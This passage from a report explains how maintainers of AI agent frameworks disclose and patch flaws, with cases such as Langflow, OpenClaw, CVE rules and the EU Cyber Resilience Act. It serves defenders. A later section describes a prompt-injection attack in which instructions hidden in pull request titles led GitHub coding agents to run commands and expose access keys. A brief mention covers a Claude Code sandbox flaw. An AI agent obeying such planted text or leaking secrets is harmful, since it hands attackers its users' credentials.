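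By that test, the fix for AutoJack should have stayed private until a package was ready. The two dev builds probably had few users, but a hostile web page could run any program on their machines. Instead, the fix appeared in a public commit, with a title that mentioned hardening the MCP WebSocket, 99 days before Microsoft disclosed the flaw.

### The order of work

After a report arrives, the maintainers should acknowledge it and then work in this order:

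1. Reproduce the flaw on the exact build in the report.
2. Run the same attack on every supported stable release.
3. Prepare a fix, with a test that fails without it.
4. Build packages for each affected line and run the attack on them.
5. Merge the fix and publish the packages, as close together as possible.
6. Announce the flaw, the affected builds and the remedy.

Maintainers can't tell whether a public fix is safe until they have done the second step, checking whether the stable release has the flaw too. If they wrongly assume that the flaw is only on the main branch, their public fix shows attackers how to attack the stable release before its users have a fix to install. Once someone has reproduced the flaw, trying the attack on the stable release usually takes a few minutes.

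Django completes the last two steps on the same day. Its developers apply the patch, upload the packages and tag the release in the repository, then post a description on their blog and notify the mailing lists. About a week earlier, they publicly announce the release date and the flaw's severity so that organizations can have staff ready. They also send the patch in confidence to operating-system vendors and a few others.

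curl allows a little more time. For a high or critical flaw, the developers merge the private branch no more than 48 hours before the release and use the interval for final tests and reviews. Attackers can therefore read the fix for up to two days before users can install it. The developers accept this risk to reduce another one, that a hurried release breaks something or fails to remove the flaw.

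Maintainers can also go wrong by publishing a fix without disclosing the flaw. Langflow's maintainers nearly did this with CVE-2026-33017, the flaw that let strangers run code on a server without logging in. Aviral Srivastava, who reported it, recalls on HackerNoon that they merged a fix and then closed the security advisory without publishing it. Srivastava explained to them that without a public record, automated alerts would not reach users and other projects could not track the problem. The maintainers, who were new to the process, then reopened and published the advisory, but they did so before they had a stable release that fixed the flaw.

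### Langflow and the patch gap

The patch gap is the time between when a fix appears in public code and when users can install a build that contains it. During this gap, anyone who reads the fix commit can see which lines were unsafe, while users are still running the unfixed code.

A fix can reveal how to exploit the flaw it repairs, as the Langflow case shows. A Langflow user can make a workflow public, for example as a chatbot on a website, so the route that runs public workflows can't require a login. The route was supposed to load the saved workflow from the server's database, but it also accepted a substitute workflow from the caller, and the server would run any Python code the substitute contained. Srivastava recommended removing the parameter that carried the substitute. An attacker who saw a commit removing that parameter would know which route to call and what to send.

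Srivastava had found the flaw in a similar way, by starting from the fix for an earlier one. The earlier flaw had let people run code through a different Langflow route without logging in, and the maintainers had fixed it by requiring a login there. Srivastava then searched for other routes that ran code from a request. Attackers can use the same method, so maintainers should search for similar mistakes before they publish a fix.

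| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February | Srivastava reports the flaw privately |
| 10 March | The maintainers acknowledge the report and merge a fix in public |
| 16 March | The maintainers publish their advisory |
| 17 March, 20:05 UTC | GitHub adds the flaw to its advisory database |
| 18 March, 16:04 UTC | Sysdig records the first attack |
| 26 March | JFrog reports that a nightly build stops the attack but stable version 1.8.2 does not |
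| 13 April | Langflow announces version 1.9 |

The patch gap for users of the stable release was about 34 days, from the merge of the fix to the announcement of version 1.9 (Langflow, 2026). Attacks were under way for at least the last 26 of those days. Engelberg and Ouzan showed 18 days before the announcement that nightly builds already had the fix.

During those weeks, the maintainers published two more stable versions, 1.8.3 and 1.8.4. Langflow's release notes for 1.8.4 list a Windows test and some documentation changes, but no security fix. The final record from the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), the group that maintains pip, is *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026). It lists both versions as affected and 1.9.0 as the first fixed version. Nobody seems to have published an attack test on either version, so the evidence that they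 were vulnerable is less direct than for 1.8.2.

Announcing the flaw early also made the record of affected versions unreliable. On 17 March, the GitHub Advisory Database entry *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) listed 1.8.1 as the last affected version and gave no fixed version. Software that checks installed packages against that range would have treated 1.8.2 as safe. According to Engelberg and Ouzan, users asked for a Docker image of 1.8.2 so they could upgrade, and the maintainers soon provided one. After JFrog's warning, the GitHub Advisory Database changed the last affected version to 1.8.2. The US government's National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-33017*, now covers every version before 1.9.0.

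### How quickly the attacks came

The widely repeated figure of 20 hours for how quickly attackers targeted a flaw in Langflow comes from Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). The cloud security company set up deliberately vulnerable Langflow servers within hours of the advisory and recorded the traffic they received. The first attack came 19 hours and 59 minutes after GitHub added the flaw to its database. The earliest attackers only checked that they could run a harmless command. Less than five hours later, another attacker copied a server's environment variables to look for credentials.

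Sysdig's measurement is sound, but it shows how long attackers took to use an exploit published in the advisory, not that they worked out the flaw from a fix. The advisory contained a complete working attack that readers could copy, and GitHub's version from 17 March, saved eleven minutes after publication, already included it. Sysdig nevertheless writes that no public exploit existed and that attackers built theirs from the advisory's description.

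The starting point is also uncertain. Srivastava dates the maintainers' advisory to 16 March, a day before GitHub added it to the database, so attackers may have had closer to two days. Sysdig's decoy servers did not exist between 10 March, when the fix became public, and the announcement a week later, so they could not have recorded any attacks in that period.

The Langflow case is good evidence against publishing a working exploit before users have a release that stops it. The maintainers could have left the exploit out of the advisory and directed readers to a fixed nightly build. Attackers could still have studied the fix commit, but they would have had to develop an exploit themselves.

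Sysdig also cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks how soon attackers exploit published flaws. The median time fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024, while organizations take about 20 days to install a patch. The median covers only exploited flaws, so it is a poor guide to the typical flaw, which may never attract an attack. However, attackers are likely to target a flaw that lets strangers run code on a server full of access keys.

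### What AI changes

Before language models, an attacker who wanted to turn a fix into an exploit had to read the code change, work out how to reach the unsafe lines and write a program to do it. This could take a skilled person days, and few people had the skill. A model can now do much of this work.

Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains software written in the OCaml programming language, opened a pull request to fix a path traversal flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web programs. Within ten minutes, Madhavapeddy saw requests on a web server that matched the flaw's exact pattern, according to a summary in the security newsletter tl;dr sec (*Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*).

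Madhavapeddy had also tested how easily a model could write the attack. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused for security reasons, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a working exploit in under a minute from a vague description of the flaw. One company's safeguards therefore gave no protection, since an attacker could use another company's model.

The one-minute exploit is the stronger evidence because Madhavapeddy ran the test directly, but it is a single test of a common kind of flaw, and a more complicated one would probably take longer. The ten-minute figure is harder to interpret because automated scanners constantly try path traversal on web servers, so the requests could have been a coincidence. There is also no evidence that a model produced them. The newsletter also reports that the mean time to exploitation is now negative, meaning that attacks on average begin before the patch. A few flaws that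 attackers used secretly for months can easily skew a mean, so this doesn't imply that most attacks come before a patch.

Even so, maintainers should plan on hours rather than weeks, and assume that a hint can be enough. A commit title such as "fix path check in file server" may give a model most of what it needs to find the flaw, even if the maintainers describe the change as routine elsewhere.

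### Whether to keep fixing main-branch flaws in public

Fixing flaws in public still makes sense for source-only code. The flawed code is already public, so an attacker's model could find the flaw without a fix to guide it. A private process would not hide the code, and it would delay the fix for users of the main branch, who can otherwise get it as soon as it is merged. But a public fix does make the attacker's search much easier, because it points to a few lines among many thousands.

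Maintainers can limit that advantage by shortening the time a fix is public before it is merged. The requests to Madhavapeddy's server began while the pull request was still open, and a change stays visible for as long as it waits for review. For a serious flaw, two maintainers can write and review the fix privately, then open the pull request and merge it within minutes. GitHub offers temporary private forks for this, but according to the newsletter they don't have access to the project's automated tests, so the maintainers would need to run the tests on their own machines.

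If a pre-release package has the flaw, the maintainers should also start a new build as soon as they merge the fix, rather than wait for the next scheduled one. On Gemini CLI's normal schedule, a fix merged on a Wednesday would take thirteen days to reach the stable release. That delay gives testers time to find bugs, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit a serious flaw.

If a flaw also affects a stable release, the maintainers should keep the fix private until the packages are ready, because most users can't get it by fetching the main branch. curl makes an exception for low- and medium-severity flaws, but this is less suitable for agent frameworks, where lesser flaws can combine into a serious one, as three did in OpenClaw. A public fix for one of the three could have revealed a flaw that an attacker still needed.

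Madhavapeddy finds problems with two alternatives to secrecy, continuous updates and traffic filtering. Google can update Chrome continuously because it is a single program, but a library may be part of a hundred products that its maintainers don't control. Cloud companies can block an attack in network traffic before users update, but small open-source projects have no network of their own to filter. Filtering also wouldn't have stopped AutoJack, because the malicious request went from one program to another on the same computer.

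### An advisory that waited for the package

OpenClaw's maintainers handled a flaw in a better order in February 2026. OpenClaw can confine an agent to one folder, called a sandbox, but when the agent attached a media file to a message, the check on the file's location also accepted anything in the computer's general temporary folder. An attacker who could influence that location could have made OpenClaw send out another program's temporary files.

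OpenClaw's maintainers found the flaw in 2026.2.23, then the newest version on npm. They wrote an advisory that named the next version, 2026.2.24, as the fixed one, but waited to publish the advisory. According to a note in GitHub Advisory Database's *Temporary path handling could write outside OpenClaw temp boundary* (2026), they filled in the version early so that the advisory would be "ready for publication once that npm release is available". On 25 February they updated the advisory to confirm that 2026.2.24 was on npm and contained the three fix commits. GitHub added the advisory to its database on 3 March.

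By the time the flaw appeared in the database, users could install a fixed package and check for the correct version number. OpenClaw's version numbers appear to be release dates. If they are, the maintainers published the fix about two days after confirming the flaw. The advisory doesn't date the fix commits, so the exact patch gap is unknown.

The update is the most important part of this routine because a release can go out without the fix, as Langflow 1.8.2 did. Before confirming the planned version number, someone should download the published package and run the attack on it. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026), about a more serious OpenClaw flaw, has a similar note for version 2026.2.23, so the maintainers seem to use this routine regularly.

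Rereading the whole draft at this stage can also catch mistakes. The temporary-file advisory still describes 2026.2.24 as the "planned next release" above the update that confirms it. Its title also refers to writing files outside the boundary, while the details describe reading them. Neither mistake would stop a user from installing the right version, but the title could mislead someone deciding how urgently to do it.

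### When to yank a build and when to replace it

Maintainers can yank a bad pre-release from PyPI even if they don't have a fix. pip then warns anyone who requests that exact version and shows the maintainers' reason. Publishing a replacement release takes more work, but it can also reach people who already have the bad build.

If the maintainers yanked both of AutoGen Studio's dev builds, a request for the newest pre-release would fetch the stable release 0.4.2.2, which has neither the flaw nor the MCP connection. That would protect new users, but someone who already had 0.4.3.dev2 would keep it, because pip doesn't move to an older version during an upgrade. A fixed build numbered 0.4.3.dev3 would reach that person the next time they upgraded with pre-releases enabled.

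The best remedy is usually to release a fixed build and then yank every affected pre-release. If the maintainers yank the bad build first, people who need its features may pin the yanked version or copy the main branch, which may have the same flaw. The maintainers should yank older affected builds too, since somebody's configuration file may pin an old nightly build.

Yanking the flawed build before releasing a fix makes sense when the fix is more than a few days away, an older build is safe, and the flaw is serious or already public. It also suits projects that nobody actively maintains. AutoGen Studio has had no new package since the fix, but yanking the dev builds would take a few minutes. The reason shown to users can be as short as "Install 0.4.2.2 instead", which doesn't help an attacker much.

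Yanking a release achieves little if the next version down has the same flaw. In March, yanking only Langflow 1.8.2 would have sent new users to 1.8.1, which was also vulnerable. Yanking every affected version would have left a plain install command with nothing to fetch, because the nightly builds had a separate package name. Some people would have preferred a failed installation to a vulnerable server, but it would have disrupted those who ran Langflow safely on a closed network. The better remedy was a small stable release with the fix added to 1.8.2.

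If a package contains malicious code, the maintainers should save a copy for investigators and then have the package removed altogether, because anyone who has pinned the version will still get it if it is only yanked. For an ordinary flaw, leaving the yanked package in place lets researchers check later which builds were affected.

npm has no exact equivalent of a yank. Maintainers can move a tag such as `preview` back to a safe version, as Google does with Gemini CLI. They can also mark the bad version as deprecated, which shows a warning to anyone who installs it. As on PyPI, neither step changes what people have already installed, so the announcement has to name the pre-release versions and tell their users what to do.

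## Advisories, CVE numbers and legal duties for unfinished software

An advisory warns only the people who read it, and many organizations rely instead on scanners, which compare installed packages with databases of known flaws. Much of the data comes from CVE records, the catalogue entries behind CVE identifiers. Flaws in early builds don't always get a record, and an inaccurate record can cause false alarms for some users and leave others unwarned.

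### Who assigns CVE identifiers

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organization that may assign CVE identifiers. Software companies, open-source foundations, security researchers and national response teams can become CNAs, each for an approved range of products or research. CNAs must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The current version took effect on 25 August 2026.

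The CNA with the most relevant scope, often the software's maker, gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. If a flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root has up to another 72 hours to get a different CNA to assign the number. If the flaw is still private and the CNA decides it isn't a vulnerability, the person asking has to go through a dispute process.

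The rules recommend but do not require that a CNA assign an identifier, even before a fix exists, if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is or will become public, and the product is within its scope. Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs to decide based only on the type of technology, and gives AI as an example. A CNA therefore can't reject a flaw just because it is in an AI product, but it can still conclude that the behavior isn't a vulnerability.

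The August revision also added guidance on insecure default settings. CNAs should generally treat these as vulnerabilities, especially if they are surprising or directly exploitable, but may make an exception for defaults that are well documented and widely known. An agent framework with login off by default could fall under either the general rule or the exception, depending on how clearly its documentation warns users.

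### Whether a public repository is "publicly available"

Under rule 4.2.10, CNAs should not assign identifiers to flaws in products that "are not and were never publicly available". The rules do not define that phrase. No rule mentions development branches, pre-release packages or unreleased code, and the revision history lists no change on the subject.

Code in a public repository is publicly available in the ordinary sense, because anyone can download and run it. This is even clearer for a pre-release package on PyPI. The rule also refers to products rather than versions, so it doesn't seem to exclude a flaw in an unreleased version of a product that is already public. The exclusion fits better with software that a company wrote for itself and never distributed.

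A CNA could argue that a repository is only where developers work, and that the product is what they release from it. The rules allow this view because they rely heavily on each CNA's judgment. However, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier. The rules permit an identifier for a flaw found only on a main branch and slightly favor assigning one, but a reporter can't count on getting it.

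CNAs differ in whether they assign CVE identifiers to flaws in unreleased software. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation assigns them only for flaws in publicly released software, "not just in development branches". Google assigned one to the CrabbyAVIF flaw, which never reached a public Android release. The current rules do not require a beta version to be widely used, although Wikipedia's article *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* states this condition.

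A maintainer can more easily argue for a CVE identifier when the flaw is in a published pre-release package. AutoJack had no identifier when Microsoft disclosed it, but two of the affected builds were on PyPI, so rule 4.2.10 would not have been a good reason to withhold one.

### The Nokogiri dispute

Nokogiri is a Ruby library for reading HTML and XML. On 22 June 2025, VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, published CVE-2025-6494 for a memory error in Nokogiri, less than 16 hours after reserving the identifier. A Spanish translation of the description in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6494* (2025) still lists every version up to 1.18.7 as affected, so the original description seems to have done the same.

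Eight days later, VulDB updated the record. It now lists a single commit as affected, has the label "disputed", and includes the maintainer's explanation that the flawed code reached the main branch but never an official release.

The report to VulDB may explain the error, because its title identified the software as "nokogiri v1.18.7 (commit a024cff)". The main branch may still have had the last release's version number, so someone testing it could easily conclude that the release had the flaw too.

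A working group at the Open Source Security Foundation discussed the case at two meetings that summer. According to OpenSSF (2025), some scanners had flagged versions of Nokogiri that did not contain the flaw. The group could not tell whether the record or the scanners caused the error. The record lacked the `versionType` field, which specifies how a scanner should read a version, for example as a Git commit. The group also criticized the poor communication with the maintainer.

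The correction removed the false claim about releases, but people who run the main branch still cannot rely on the record to check whether they are affected. OSV's *CVE-2025-6494* (2025), as updated in October 2026, lists a single commit as both the first and the last affected, and lists the fix commit separately. A developer who copied the branch at another commit before the fix could have the flaw without matching the record. A range from the commit that introduced the flaw to the one that fixed it would cover every affected commit.

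Nokogiri's maintainers had good reason to object, but a ban on identifiers for unreleased code would go too far. Members of the working group pointed out that people run some software directly from its repository, such as GitHub Actions, the automated tasks that developers attach to their projects. Users get every version of that software from the repository.

The group considered proposing that the CVE rules include guidance on development branches. The rules that took effect a year later contain no such guidance, although under them CNAs should make a reasonable effort to notify the software's maker before assigning an identifier.

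CNAs will face this question more often as language models find more flaws. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by 2 November. These had 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, so at most 14% had either. That figure doesn't measure how often requests were refused, because maintainers had patched only 629 of the flaws as far as Anthropic knew, and many of the others may still be private.

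The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial for AI companies that find flaws on this scale. A participating company has to contact the software's maker before disclosing a flaw. If the maker isn't a CNA, the company can assign an identifier itself after 72 hours, unless another CNA already has. The company must also identify the product by its repository or download and give the most useful information it can about affected versions, "such as ranges of released versions". These requirements might have prevented the Nokogiri mix-up, but they don't specify how to describe a flaw that no released version contains.

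### Rewarding people who report early

Researchers often treat a CVE identifier as public credit for their work. *Incentives for pre-release reporting* (Weimer, May 2020) points out that withholding identifiers from unreleased code rewards researchers for waiting to report a flaw until the feature is released, when the flaw has reached far more people.

Florian Weimer, who wrote from a Red Hat address, was not sure the CVE Program worked this way and asked others on the mailing list to say so if it didn't. Weimer gave no examples of researchers who had waited. Waiting is also risky, because someone else may report the flaw first or the developers may remove it before the release. Nobody seems to have measured how the incentive to wait affects researchers.

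The Nokogiri case shows the drawback of the opposite policy. VulDB rated the flaw's severity at 3.3 out of 10 on one standard scale, and an attacker needed access to the local machine. The record still caused alerts for people whose versions were unaffected.

Maintainers can avoid much of this conflict by crediting the finder in an advisory or release notes, or by paying a bounty, without requesting a CVE identifier. This is usually enough if the flaw was on the main branch for only a few days and no package contains it.

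Maintainers should request a CVE identifier for a flaw in a pre-release package, because the package may still be on people's machines and a scanner can recognize its version number. Under the CVE rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should disclose a flaw and assign an identifier if people other than the CNA or the maker need to act, as users of a flawed package do. Maintainers should also request an identifier for a flaw in source-only code if they tell people in their documentation to run it.

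### How to write the affected range

A scanner usually needs the first affected version and the first fixed version. It then flags an installed version if

```
first affected <= installed version < first fixed
```

An advisory's range of affected versions excludes the fixed version. A project that develops two lines at once needs a separate range for each, because a single range will either miss affected versions or include fixed ones.

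CVE-2026-4810, a flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit that let strangers run code on a server, affected both the stable 1.x line and an alpha version of 2.0. The fixes were in 1.28.1 and 2.0.0a2. The version ranges in NVD's data are correct, but the written description lists 1.7.0 "through 1.28.1" and 2.0.0a1 through 2.0.0a2 as affected, then lists 1.28.1 and 2.0.0a2 as fixed. A reader who looked only at the description couldn't tell whether 1.28.1 was safe. The CVE rules forbid a description that contradicts the rest of its record.

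The error then spread to OSV, a database of open-source package advisories that scanners can use. OSV converted the record automatically and took the range from the description instead of the correct data. A separate notice from the Python Packaging Authority, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-344* (2026), contains a different error, omitting the stable line.

| Source | Versions listed as affected | Problem |
|---|---|---|
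| NVD, structured data | 1.7.0 to just before 1.28.1, and 2.0.0a1 | None |
| NVD, description | 1.7.0 through 1.28.1, and 2.0.0a1 through 2.0.0a2 | Includes both fixed versions |
| GitLab | 1.7.0 to just before 1.28.1, and 2.0.0a1 | None |
| OSV, automatic conversion | Everything before 1.28.1 | Adds 15 versions older than 1.7.0 and omits the alpha |
| OSV, Python notice | 2.0.0a1 | Omits every stable version |

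These are copies from between April and October 2026, and their publishers may have corrected some since. The omissions were more dangerous than the false alarms. A scanner that used only the Python notice would not have alerted someone running stable version 1.20.0 to a flaw that Google rated 9.3 out of 10.

The record has two smaller faults. Its only reference links to the change log for version 1.27.4, which is within the range of versions listed as affected. It is also labeled "exclusively hosted service", which the CVE rules reserve for products that exist only online. But developers install the Agent Development Kit on their own machines, and the record includes instructions for upgrading local copies. Someone who saw only the label might assume that Google had already dealt with the problem.

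An OpenClaw advisory from March 2026 describes a flaw accurately but lists the wrong range of affected versions. When a new user signed in to Anthropic through OpenClaw's macOS app, then in beta, the app put a secret into a web address, where it could leak. According to OSV's *GHSA-6g25-pc82-vfwp* (2026), the command-line tool's setup was not affected. But the range covers every version of the `openclaw` npm package before 2026.2.25, so a scanner would warn people who had never used the Mac app.

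The maintainers may have chosen the npm package because the advisory form asked for one and the app had no package of its own. It is better to list the app as a separate product. If the form doesn't allow this, the title should begin with "macOS beta app only" so that people who get a false alarm can dismiss it quickly.

### A notice for a flaw found only in development builds

Suppose the invented framework exampleagent has reached stable version 1.0. Its maintainers then add a WebSocket for starting tools, but forget the login check. The flaw is in two development builds, 1.1.dev1 and 1.1.dev2, and the maintainers fix it in 1.1.dev3. Their notice could read:

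```
exampleagent 1.1 development builds: anyone who can reach
the tool WebSocket can run programs

Affected packages:  1.1.dev1 and 1.1.dev2 (PyPI)
Fixed package:      1.1.dev3 (PyPI)
Affected source:    copies of the main branch that contain
                    commit 4e1f0c2 but not commit 9b7d3aa
Not affected:       stable releases, up to and including 1.0

Impact: An attacker who can connect to exampleagent can run
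any program with your permissions, without logging in.

To check:  pip show exampleagent
To fix:    pip install exampleagent==1.1.dev3
To return to the stable release:
           pip install exampleagent==1.0

If you copied the main branch, the version number may not show whether you have the fix. To get it, you can update to commit 9b7d3aa or later, then reinstall with `--upgrade`.

Tests: The attack worked on 1.1.dev1 and 1.1.dev2.
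It failed on 1.0 and 1.1.dev3.
```

The advisory's title identifies the development builds because many people read only the title. The advisory also lists the unaffected releases, so that users of the stable version don't have to work out whether they are affected. The test results are worth including because they show that the maintainers checked each package instead of inferring from the repository whether it was affected.

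The machine-readable range needs the same care, and several versions of it look reasonable:

| Range in the record | What a scanner would flag |
|---|---|
| Before 1.1.dev3 | Both flawed builds and every stable release up to 1.0 |
| From 1.1.dev1 to before 1.1 | Both flawed builds and the fixed build, 1.1.dev3 |
| From 1.1.dev1 to before 1.1.dev3 | Only the two flawed builds |

If the maintainers have not published a fixed package, as with AutoGen Studio, they should list each flawed version. An open-ended range would also flag any later fixed build until someone corrected the record.

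Source-only copies need a second range of affected versions, written as commits and labelled with the type `git`. Few scanners can match a commit range to an installed copy, so the written instructions matter more for people who use source-only copies.

### Agent flaws without identifiers

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on three coding agents that run as automated tasks on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan developed it with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. The attacker hid instructions in text the agent would read, such as the title of a pull request. The agent then ran commands and posted access keys where the attacker could see them.

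All three companies confirmed the findings and paid for them, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic paid $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500. But Lyons (2026) reported in The Register's *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of them had issued a CVE identifier or a public advisory. Guan complained that some users had pinned a vulnerable version and might never find out.

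The companies did not answer The Register's questions, but they did respond to Guan. GitHub first called the flaw a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, and later a known architectural limitation. Anthropic rated it critical, raised its score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and blocked one of the tools used in the attack. It also updated its documentation to warn that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should only be used for trusted pull requests. According to Guan, Google added further instructions to its agent's prompt.

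There is a reasonable argument against assigning CVE numbers to prompt injection flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes prompt injection as a gray area because the weakness comes partly from how models behave and the available remedies are incomplete. A CVE record works best when a later version removes the flaw, and no version of these agents could be guaranteed to do that. Guan believed the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work with some changes.

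That argument is weaker for Anthropic's and Google's tools than for GitHub's. Users choose which version of those two tools to run, and they could reduce their risk by updating or by requiring a maintainer's approval before the tool ran. The CVE rules recommend disclosure when users need to act, even if no fix exists. A severity of 9.4 is also hard to reconcile with a change to a documentation page that existing users had little reason to reread. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, so its users had no version to replace, but an advisory could still have told them to change any exposed keys.

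Publishing an advisory and assigning a CVE identifier are separate decisions. Even if the companies doubted that the attack deserved an identifier, they could have published a short notice describing the change and listing the versions without it.

Guan made a similar complaint in May about a flaw in the sandbox that limits Claude Code's network access. According to The Register's *Even Claude agrees*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had found and patched the flaw before Guan reported it. Guan accepted this but objected that there was still no advisory, CVE identifier or note in the change log.

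eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since assigned CVE-2026-54316 to a prompt injection flaw that let attackers use a malicious GitHub issue to take control of Claude Code and steal credentials. Flaws that rely on prompt injection can therefore get CVE identifiers.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

CVE identifiers are voluntary, but companies that supply software in the European Union also have legal duties, mainly under the Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024). The Act covers hardware and software supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", including software from outside the EU.

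Most requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product now has 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning, and must send fuller reports later. For example, a company that sells software built on Langflow would have to report attacks that exploit a Langflow flaw in its product. Such a report doesn't replace an advisory, because users still need to know which version to install.

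The official text is marked "This act has been changed", but the changes are more likely to be corrections than new requirements, because the current consolidated version has the same date as the original publication, 20 November 2024.

The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. It is more than 80 pages long and not legally binding, although Jones Day expects the authorities to use it when they interpret the rules. It changes no duty or deadline, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed it in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), partly because it makes routine security fixes less likely to create a lot of compliance work.

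#### Unfinished software

Article 4(3) of the law, reproduced by Better Regulation, allows companies to supply unfinished software that doesn't meet the security requirements, but only for the limited period that testing requires. The software must have a visible sign stating that it does not comply with the law and will not be available for any purpose other than testing.

Many early builds of agent frameworks would probably not meet these conditions. A suffix such as "dev2" marks a build as unfinished but doesn't indicate that it fails to comply with a particular law. AutoGen Studio's warning that it isn't production-ready doesn't mention compliance either. The time limit may be harder to meet, because package indexes normally keep old builds indefinitely.

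A company that wants to rely on the allowance could put a notice like this on the download page and show it when the program starts:

```
TEST BUILD. This software does not comply with
Regulation (EU) 2024/2847. It is available for testing only,
until 31 March 2028, and will not be available for any
other purpose.
```

The company would then have to withdraw the build on that date. Yanking it from PyPI might not be enough, because some people could still install it.

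The allowance doesn't mention reporting. It also describes test software as made available on the market, which suggests that the software is still a product under the law. A company that learns of an attack on its beta therefore shouldn't assume it is exempt from the 24-hour deadline.

#### Open-source projects

Whether an open-source project has duties under the law depends mainly on whether someone makes money from it. Charging for the software makes a project commercial. So can charging more than cost for technical support, accepting donations that exceed the project's costs with the aim of making a profit, or using the software as a platform for selling other services. Regular releases and financial support from companies don't make a project commercial by themselves.

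| Who is involved | Position under the law |
|---|---|
| A person who contributes code to someone else's open-source project | Outside the law |
| Volunteers who publish a framework and do not make money from it | No duties as a manufacturer |
| A foundation or company that supports a framework over time for others' commercial use, without making money from it | An "open-source software steward", with lighter duties |
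| A company that sells the framework or makes money from it in another way | A manufacturer, with the full set of duties |

Only an organization can be a steward, so a volunteer who maintains a framework alone is not one. Stewards also have to report exploited flaws, to the extent that they take part in development. A company that builds a free framework into a paid product is the manufacturer of that product, regardless of the legal status of the framework's developers.

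It is harder to tell whether a free framework from a large technology company counts as commercial, because the company may earn money from the language model the framework connects to or the cloud service it runs on. The law gives "a software platform through which the manufacturer monetises other services" as an example of commercial activity, which could describe such a framework. A framework that works equally well with competitors' models and on any computer has a better claim to be non-commercial. Companies should settle the question before publishing their next build, because 24 hours is too short to work out whether the deadline applies.

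## How to run an early build with less risk

A developer who wants a new feature of an agent framework can wait for the stable release, install a pre-release package or build the program from source, though the newest code is the hardest to keep track of.

| | Stable release | Pre-release package | Built from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Those the maintainers consider ready | Those merged when they made the build | Everything merged so far |
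| Fixes | Sometimes weeks after the main branch | When the maintainers publish another build | As soon as the maintainers merge them |
| Warnings | Advisories and scanners usually cover it | Covered if the advisory lists the build | Often none that a scanner can use |

The stable release should be the default. An early build makes sense if it has a feature the work depends on, or a fix the stable release lacks, as with Langflow's nightly builds in March 2026. If a pre-release package and the main branch both have what the developer needs, the package is the better choice because it has its own version number and anyone can check which file they received. Building from source is mainly useful for fixes that nobody has packaged.

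An early build may stay in place for years unless the team writes down why they chose it and which stable version should replace it.

### Recording what is installed

For a package, the record starts with an exact version, such as `exampleagent==1.1.dev3`. This sets the version of the framework but not of its dependencies, which may change between installations. A lock file sets those too by listing every package with its version. It also lists a hash for each package file, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so the installer can reject a file that has changed.

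PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) points out that `pip freeze` lists versions without hashes, so its output is not a lock file. Newer versions of pip have an experimental `pip lock` command. Willison (2026) ran it on two packages and got a 519-line file because it included all their dependencies.

In January 2026, researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated how a dependency can make a script unsafe after it has been reviewed. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), their script for an agent named a dependency without fixing its version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong, because no malicious package existed yet. An attacker could publish one later, and the installer would fetch it the next time the script ran.

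For a copy built from source, the record needs the commit hash. A branch name isn't enough, because `main` refers to different code each week. When pip installs directly from a Git repository, it saves the hash in a file called `direct_url.json`, next to the installed package's other records:

```
{
  "url": "(address of the repository)",
  "vcs_info": {
    "vcs": "git",
    "requested_revision": "main",
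    "commit_id": "(full commit hash)"
  }
}
```

`pip inspect` prints this information, but `pip show` doesn't print the commit. If the developer downloads the repository first and installs from the folder, pip records only the folder's location, so the developer should save the output of `git rev-parse HEAD`, which prints the commit, and `git status --short`, which lists any local changes.

### Why a scanner can miss a copy built from source

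GitHub's Dependabot warns developers about vulnerable dependencies. It uses advisories that GitHub's staff have matched to packages and version ranges, according to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026).

AutoGen Studio's main branch had version number 0.7.2 both before and after the AutoJack fix, so no range of version numbers can separate flawed copies of the branch from fixed ones. If an advisory listed only the two flawed pre-releases, a scanner would miss flawed copies of the main branch, and if it listed everything up to 0.7.2, the scanner would also flag fixed copies.

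A security team can check the commit instead. In a full copy of the repository, this command prints a message if the installed commit includes the fix:

```
git merge-base --is-ancestor b047730 INSTALLED && echo "fix present"
```

To find copies that need this check, the team can search its computers for `direct_url.json`. Pip creates that file when someone installs a package from a repository, a folder or a web address, but not when they install it by name from an index. The search will miss programs that people run from a downloaded folder without installing them.

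### Isolating the build

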